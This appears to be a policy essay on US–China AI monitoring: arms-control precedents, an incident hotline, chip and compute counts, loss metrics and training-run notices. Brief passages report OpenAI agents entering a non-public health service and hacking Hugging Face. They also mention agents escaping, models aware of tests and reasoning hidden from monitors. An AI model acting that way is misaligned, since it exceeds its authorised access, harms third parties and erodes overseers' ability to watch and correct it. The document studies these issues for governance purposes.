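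New START was the most intrusive of the five. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to carry out 18 inspections a year. On some visits inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it under a cover, which no satellite can do. The two sides made 328 inspections from early 2011 to March 2020. Their full quotas over nine years would have come to about 324, so they used practically every inspection they were allowed. The 25,000 notifications averaged five or six a day over twelve years, and most were routine reports that a missile or bomber had moved or changed status.

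Routine notices are valuable because an analyst who knows that a missile left its base for maintenance does not have to wonder why its launcher is empty. In January 2023, the US government said it could no longer certify Russian compliance with New START. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the exchanges stopped. American intelligence could still count silos and submarines, but its estimate of the warheads on them became less certain.

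### Did information build the trust, or did trust allow the information?

The agreements with the most intrusive inspections were signed when relations were already improving. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles dates from 1987 and the first START treaty from 1991, when Gorbachev was dismantling much of what the West feared. If mistrust fell afterwards, the inspections may have reduced it, or the change in Soviet policy may have led to both the inspections and the fall in mistrust. States accept more monitoring when they trust each other more, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is.

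Selection also biases the evidence in the other direction. Governments installed the hotline after a nuclear crisis and wrote the naval agreement after a series of collisions. Anyone who compared pairs of states with and without hotlines would find more hostility among those with them, and might wrongly conclude that hotlines cause it.

The best recent attempt to measure the strictness of monitoring does not solve this problem, though it clarifies it. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University, during a two-day research event in April 2026. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features:

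- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether an independent body or the parties themselves inspect
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The first two are weighted most heavily. START I scores 58.69, New START 56.84, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82. Open Skies scores 36.47, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scores 18.82.

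The most dangerous weapons have stricter checks on average, by 13.97 points, but there are large exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the politics of each negotiation. The strictest agreements were mostly bilateral deals in which each side had equal reason and equal ability to demand checks on the other. Multilateral deals on equally dangerous weapons had weaker checks. This is direct evidence of a selection effect, in which political conditions shape how much monitoring states accept. A comparison of strictly and loosely monitored agreements is therefore partly a comparison of political conditions.

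The score also measures only an agreement's written terms. New START would still score 56.84 in 2024, although no inspector had visited a base for four years. The team chose the weights, and users of its online tool can change them. The scores are therefore useful for comparing the design of agreements, but they don't measure how mistrust changed after an agreement took effect.

The Iran deal comes closer to separating the two, because it combined strict inspection with deep hostility. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its terms, but the United States still left in 2018. American critics objected mainly to what the deal left out, such as missiles, and to when its limits would expire. Inspecting uranium sites showed whether Iran was complying, as intended, but could do little about the larger fear, which was about Iran's intentions.

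In March 2020 the United States and Russia halted New START inspections because of Covid-19, not mistrust. If their relationship had depended on inspections, one might have expected the pause to damage it. Yet the daily notifications continued, and in February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years. Inspections never resumed because Russia refused to allow them in August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine had wrecked relations. I see little sign that the pause in inspections caused the mistrust that later ended them.

 

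*Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley, 2007) uses case studies to examine whether security organisations reduce the risk of war by making rivals more transparent to each other. The cases include the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after 1815, and UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Lindley found that the UN's buffer-zone monitors had surprising difficulty increasing transparency. The missions that helped rebuild Namibia and Cambodia did better, and used information to refute harmful rumours.

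The difference is likely because armies on either side of a buffer zone already watch each other closely, so a UN patrol adds little. Villagers who hear that the other party is about to attack have fewer ways to check. For AI, this suggests that a monitor would add least by reporting the location of large data centres, which satellites already show, and most by reporting on unreleased models and the purpose of training runs. The comparison is loose because the people the UN reassured in Namibia and Cambodia were mostly voters and local factions, and a foreign ministry is harder to persuade.

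Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well verification has worked under three types of nuclear agreement and compared the difficulties with those of verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. It concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to build an early, incomplete system with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Nuclear inspection developed in this way. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 because they visited mainly declared sites, and states then gave them wider powers.

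Together, the cases give fairly good evidence that information prevents particular misreadings when both sides want to avoid them. The evidence that it changes how rivals regard each other in general is much weaker.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The White House described the meeting as a "candid and constructive discussion" in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the effort then stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with real technical experts. In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

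The new attempt began in the trade talks on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials therefore lead the talks on both sides, and they have access to their presidents but no particular knowledge of AI accidents.

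Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington a few days later. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match almost word for word on two points: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ in two details:

- The White House refers throughout to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council refers to AI.
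- The American text promises the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text promises it "in November 2026".

The first difference is probably harmless if both governments mean the same technology, but an official deciding whether a faulty chatbot counts as a "super intelligence" incident could reasonably hesitate. Neither text commits either country to report a training run, a chip count or a safety test.

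EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Two events from the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to define a reportable incident. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event targeted China, but the same behaviour could have reached a Chinese network. A threshold low enough to cover both events might produce frequent alerts, but one that required proven harm to the other country would bring the warning too late.

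Both incidents also began inside a company. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies the absence of the private sector as a key gap. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so the speed of the channel depends on how quickly OpenAI or DeepSeek must report to its own government.

Whether the November exchange took place depends on whether the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they discussed the subject, counts. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already interpreted the promised exchange as that meeting. But Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that the Americans expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December, there seems to have been no public account of a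 separate session on testing methods, nor any announcement that the channel was working.

The leaders themselves agreed on little of substance. Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent counted the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, a statement of principle, among the trip's major achievements.

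### What standard the channel should meet

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and channel in the September agreement should be judged as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk that a crisis begins or grows by accident. Lonergan accepts that they achieve almost nothing as arms control, since they would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

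The argument relies on an interest the rivals share. Both governments expect military advantages from AI, but both also worry about its effect on decisions about nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage mutual trust. A state can act on that worry through a channel that doesn't weaken its position in the competition. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance but also sees new challenges and opportunities in today's politics and in the technology.

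Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not need to trust each other before setting up the channel. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His argument is persuasive, and the naval agreement of 1972 supports it. But the channel's effect is hard to assess, because a crisis that does not occur leaves no record. Outsiders could still ask, long before any emergency, about test calls, the rank of the people who answer and how quickly they reply.

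China's record with earlier hotlines is the main reason to doubt that one for AI would work. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to get an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two defence ministries had set up a direct telephone link about fifteen years earlier, so equipment was not the obstacle. Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to settle on a position, or may have refused the call to show displeasure, and either could happen with an AI hotline.

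Regular meetings have worked somewhat better. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the maritime safety talks that the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in April 2024. Officials therefore lost this contact at a tense time, when they might have needed it.

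Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Named duty officers could, for example, hold a monthly call and discuss a minor incident even when nothing serious has happened. An official who has already reported a dozen small failures, and seen that the other side did not exploit them, will find it easier to report a large one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least announce who will answer the hotline.

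## Choosing what to observe

Unlike a hotline, which carries whatever officials decide to report on the day, regular monitoring requires the sides to agree in advance on a list of what each will report or let others see. An item on that list can be accurate and still useless. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Pretraining* is the first stage of a training run, in which the model learns to predict text. A count of Anthropic's chips would not help a Chinese official confirm the delay, because the company would have the same chips in the same buildings. The chips would probably also draw about as much power, since engineers could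 use them for experiments or for customers in the meantime. The official would need a record of training runs or a witness inside the company.

A government that watches a rival's AI sector mostly wants to know whether a leap in capability is coming, whether developers are taking precautions, and whether someone could steal the models. Signs of a leap appear in roughly this order: building sites and chip orders, then training runs and faster research, and finally test results. Precautions leave almost no physical trace, so evidence of them must come from documents, staff and computer systems inside companies. Security against theft is even harder to judge, because the owner of the weights may never notice a theft.

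| Observable | What it reveals | Visible without the rival's help? | How early | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip stocks** | Upper limit on training and inference | Partly | Months or years ahead | Many chips do no frontier work |
| **Data centres and power** | Where large-scale work is possible | Mostly | Often a year or more ahead | The tenant or the task can change unseen |
| **Training runs** | What a developer is attempting now | Hardly | Weeks or months before release | Better algorithms need smaller runs |
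| **Large-scale inference** | How much work AI systems do, including AI research | Hardly | While research is speeding up | Research and customer traffic look alike |
| **Test results** | What a finished model can do | For released models only | Late | Tests have ceilings, and models may recognise them |
| **Safety and security practices** | Whether precautions exist | Only what companies publish | Before harm occurs | Written rules may differ from practice |
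| **Serious incidents** | Where precautions failed | When outsiders are affected | After the fact | Careful developers may report more |

### Chips, buildings and power

A country's chip stock limits what its developers can do, but only loosely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of computing power, by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the working chips, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total, but by outside estimates it was using roughly half of its chips to select posts and advertisements in mid-2025. A rival that counted all of Meta's chips as frontier AI capacity would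 overestimate the threat.

Data centres give earlier warning because construction and grid connections come before the chips. OpenAI disclosed that the capacity of the data centres it rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is above 10 gigawatts. But a data centre can change tenants without any sign visible in satellite images. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute each developer uses separately from the compute it owns.

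*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so monitoring may need to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

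Spending is a quicker but cruder indicator. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of any such rise comes from higher prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year, so a developer could have spent 30 per cent more without getting any more computing.

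### How many chips a large training run takes

The number of chips N that a training run of C operations requires is

N = C / (R × u × T),

where R is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of that peak it achieves, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A chip with a peak of 10^15, roughly that of an H100, delivers 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time at 40 per cent of peak. Ten thousand of them therefore deliver about 3 × 10^25, and a run of 10^26 takes about 32,000.

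Newer chips reduce the number. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that supplied most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision, so about 14,000 are enough. Including its share of servers, networking and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2, or roughly 0.9 per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is consistent with a mixture of the two chips.

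| Run completed in 90 days | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10^25 operations** | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 3 MW |
| **10^26 operations** | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 | 29 MW |
| **10^27 operations** | 320,000 | 450 MW | 143,000 | 290 MW |

A site that draws 290 megawatts is easy to notice, but one that draws 3 looks like any other server hall. A developer can also make a large training run less visible by running it more slowly on fewer chips. Spread over a full year, 10^26 operations take about 3,500 B200s and 7 megawatts. The B200 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for training, so the number of chips could fall by about half.

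A developer with a large fleet can instead finish a run quickly. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, all the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would perform 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. No company would stop serving its customers to do that, but a tenth of the fleet would take only 17 days. A monthly report could therefore arrive after the run had ended, which is a good reason to ask for notice before a run starts.

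### What a threshold on training compute misses

The size of a training run has become a poorer guide to the capability of the model it produces. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. A developer might stay at the frontier without a run above 10^26 operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

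Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with a higher figure, roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That figure may be right for some companies, but it was more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one participant took the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26, which the word "most" allows.

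California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which would cover runs that 1,400 B200s can complete in three months. Sacks objected that this would impose costs on smaller developers. A lower threshold would also require monitors to watch many more sites that do nothing unusual.

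Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C/g^t operations achieves what once took C. Ho and colleagues cited estimates of a tenfold fall every two years, which put g at about 3. At g = 10, the same fall would take one year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a company would probably estimate g. For example, if it trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, the efficiency gain is about threefold.

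Davidson adds that many improvements work better in larger runs. In one hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Gains that companies measure on their biggest models may therefore overstate what the same methods would do for a small hidden project. If so, a monitor that lowered its threshold at the rate of those gains would start covering small developers sooner than the danger warranted.

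Compute is still worth counting, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. It therefore makes sense to track the total compute a developer uses for research, as well as its largest training run.

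Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason for this in numbers. In the model Tadepalli uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work by AI systems. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 per cent faster, doubling compute alone makes it 37 per cent faster, and doubling both doubles it. METR had attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra compute that Anthropic would have wanted as AI made its researchers more productive, AI's share falls below half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says that the result does not depend on this particular equation.

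### Inference and automated research

A finished model can do AI research itself, and a rule about training runs does not cover this work. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each *token*, or fragment of a word, that it produces, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the 32,000 H100s in the earlier example run such a model at 10 per cent of their peak, they produce 16 million tokens a second, enough for 320,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. On these illustrative figures, a cluster that has just finished a reportable training run can immediately supply a research workforce far larger than any AI company's research staff.

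Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because much of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is the same kind of computation as serving customers. The UN's scientific advisers hope to verify how a data centre divides its compute between training and inference. Even if the division were correctly verified, a rival could still be unsure whether the inference was improving the next model.

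The useful information about automated research is therefore inside companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The other two measures depend on how a company classifies its own work, and honest companies could classify similar work differently.

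Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and pick out four that governments might collect in confidence, perhaps only as industry-wide totals:

- the use of AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents of subversion by AI systems
- the distribution of compute
- the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff

They recommend reading the metrics together, since each is weak alone. For example, a rising capital share may mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that chips have become more expensive. There is much more reason to worry if AI is making more of the important decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work.

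Even a trusted outsider may struggle to share such evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government that read the published version would have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

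The think tank IFP proposes thresholds on the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as inference for new applications. That change would be very hard to see from outside the building.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Researchers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that came next. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, and *perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so both are lower for a better model. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

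Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits on loss. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Loss is an attractive measure for a monitor because it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. It also does not saturate as ordinary tests do, and it is available before reinforcement learning begins.

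Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures, which fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. The figures also covered three unreleased models, one of which had reached 0.238 in August. The latest was at 0.225 in November, an improvement that an analyst who could test only public models would have missed.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The losses below are OpenAI's own, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

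| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Another objection is that developers could easily worsen the loss on purpose. For example, they could change how training winds down, or train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, without weakening the final product. Customers do not choose a model for its low loss, so a worse one would do the developer almost no harm. To look worse on a broad capability test, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie.

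Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits this evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. However, better pretraining may let models do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

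These objections weaken if no limit depends on the score. Without a cap, no one would be pushed towards reinforcement learning to stay under it, and there would be less reason to worsen the score deliberately, though a state might still want to seem further behind than it is. The score would still not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Companies would also remain difficult to compare because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which data it uses. To compare their models, two states would need to test them on the same unseen text. The results would show which state was ahead, and that kind of information can make a close race more dangerous. Pachocki conceded that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". China now has these figures for two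 American companies without having given any in return.

### Tests, precautions and incidents

Test results come closest to what a rival wants to know, but they arrive late, and tests can measure capability only up to a limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A large improvement beyond that limit would hardly show in the scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Scores also depend on test conditions. In Kaplan's published comparison, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so a gap of a few points may partly reflect the set-up. A foreign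 reader would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a separate verification problem.

Some evidence of precautions is already public. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A foreign ministry can read the resulting documents to see what a company has promised. To check whether the company keeps its promises, a monitor could ask which actions AI systems may take without human approval, or how researchers divide their time, which are both among Chan and colleagues' metrics. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide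 range of claims. Interviews are more useful when staff can speak safely, which is harder to ensure in a secret state project than in a company.

Security practices are awkward to monitor because the rival asking about them may also be the one most likely to steal the model. A state has a legitimate reason to ask, since its own restraint achieves little if a third party can steal the other side's best model. But a detailed description of the defences would help an attacker. A better report would give the date of the last independent attempt to extract the weights, who made it and whether it succeeded, but leave out the methods used.

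Serious incidents reveal failures that may not show in written policies, though only after the fact. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company, so outsiders were bound to find out. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If an agent escapes but the company contains it on its own network, outsiders might never know. Incident counts are also easy to misread. A developer that reports 30 incidents may have weaker controls than one that reports 3, or it may look harder, so a monitor should ask how each developer searches for incidents.

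### Counting without a cap

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI has nothing for monitors to count. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, but AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, with "no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, neither inspections nor ceilings suit computing time, weights, talent or electricity. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law forces American companies to comply.

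Much of this objection concerns caps and doesn't apply to monitoring without them. The claim that inputs are beyond inspection is hard to reconcile with the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to control "the chips already in the wild". Officials could not do that without knowing where the chips are and who uses them. Dodge and Hochberg also call hardware the most visible of the industrial chokepoints. Their examples of evasion include fraud charges in Singapore over servers with restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. These examples show that current counts miss a good deal, which is a reason to improve them.

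An inventory does not show how the items on it are used. To report what a model was for, a monitor would need records of what people asked it to do, and neither government would hand those over. But purpose matters less to a state that fears a leap in capability, because the technology is general. A model that is much better at research and programming will probably also be better at finding flaws in military networks, whatever its developer built it for.

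The objection about unequal compliance is harder to answer. American developers publish loss curves and safety frameworks, and courts can enforce the state laws. China could accept the same terms and submit false declarations. Without a cap, a false declaration would not conceal a breach, but it could still persuade US officials that they have more time than they do. The two governments would be prudent to begin with items that each can partly check for itself, and chip stocks are the best candidate. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the chip supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of its stock, so a chip register would be easier to check if the two governments started it soon.

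## Collecting declarations and checking them from outside

A chip register lists the chips a state has, but a rival that fears a sudden leap in capability also wants to know what the state is about to do with them. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China would provide this information by each announcing any training run above a set size before it began. Neither would allow a large run that it had not declared and opened to monitoring. That ban makes the arrangement stricter than monitoring alone, but neither side would have to cap its development. Each would give up some ability to surprise the other in return for warning of the other's large runs.

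National law in both countries would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint technical office would receive selected records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. Daley treats the two-country version as a simplification, because a working system would also need help from other states that host chips or rent them out.

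### What the notice would contain

Daley does not specify what the notice should contain. The draft below assumes a threshold of 10^25 operations and an American company planning a run of 10^26 operations.

| Field | Example entry | Why it is there | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Site** | One building in Texas, with coordinates | The other side can look for it | Weak for commercial sites, strong for military ones |
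| **Chips** | 14,000 Nvidia B200s | They limit how fast the run can go | Moderate; China may not want to reveal how many working chips its factories supply |
| **Owner and developer** | A cloud company owns the chips and an AI company rents them | Several notices may belong to one project | Moderate, because customers expect confidentiality |
| **Start date and length** | 1 March 2027, 90 days | There is time to ask questions before the model exists | Moderate, because a series of dates reveals a developer's rhythm |
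| **Planned compute** | 10^26 operations | It indicates the size of the step | Moderate at first, stronger once the model is on sale |
| **Purpose** | General-purpose model for public release | Military projects worry a rival most | Very strong |
| **Tests planned** | Hacking and biological-weapons tests before any internal use | They are evidence of precautions | Weak where companies already publish such plans |

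Chinese officials can check the declared chips, dates and planned compute against one another with simple arithmetic. The entries in this notice agree, since 14,000 B200s can perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the company had declared the same chips and dates but only 10^25 operations, the work would take about 9 days, and officials could reasonably ask what the chips would do for the other 81.

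Declarations need separate entries for a data centre's owner and the developer using it. When xAI rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a notice that named only the owner would have pointed Chinese officials to the wrong developer. It would also help if the cloud provider and the developer reported separately. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 that an international regime covering both groups could expose a developer that split one run between several providers or countries to avoid scrutiny, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). Trager would have providers report only metadata where possible, to protect their customers, and accepted that national security might require exceptions. Those exceptions could hide secret military runs, which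 rivals would most want to know about.

States would probably resist the purpose field more than any other. No government will announce that it is training a model to break into foreign networks, and the other side could do little to check a more innocent answer. A choice between "commercial", "scientific" and "government" may be the most either side would accept. Planned compute is also sensitive, because once the model is on sale a rival can compare its performance with the compute used to train it and estimate how efficient the developer's methods are. Daley adds that even narrow reports, taken in sequence, may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country can assemble computing power.

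Honest notices will often turn out wrong, because companies postpone runs, lose chips to faults or abandon a model halfway. A second notice at the end of each run, with the actual dates and compute, would show both governments how much plans usually change, so they would be less likely to mistake an ordinary delay for deception.

### What companies already have to report

The closest American precedent was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about planned training runs above 10^26 operations and about the location and computing power of their largest clusters. Those reports would have supplied most of the information in the notice. California's SB 53, as passed later in 2025, mainly covers the notice's last field. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report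 on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require them to announce a training run before it starts.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring advance notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 operations, or after the company learns that it will. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so they may know this before training begins. The technical documents that the Act requires also cover training compute, training time and energy use. But the Act applies only to models that companies offer in Europe, so a Chinese laboratory that never sells there would not have to report anything to the Commission. The Act also exempts models built only for military or national security purposes.

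China's rules address a different concern, AI's influence on public opinion. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of such influence have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The filings give the government a list of developers and some information about their training data. The requirement has no compute threshold and does not cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

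A US–China notice could therefore reuse the companies' paperwork on tests and, in Europe, on compute. Requiring companies to report sites, chips and start dates would take new laws in both countries. Transferring the information abroad would also take new laws, since companies handed over much of it on the understanding that their own regulator would keep it.

### Reading a data centre from above

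Suppose the notice arrives and names a building in Texas. Chinese officials can begin with a satellite image. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the installation, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the units, measure their fans and calculate

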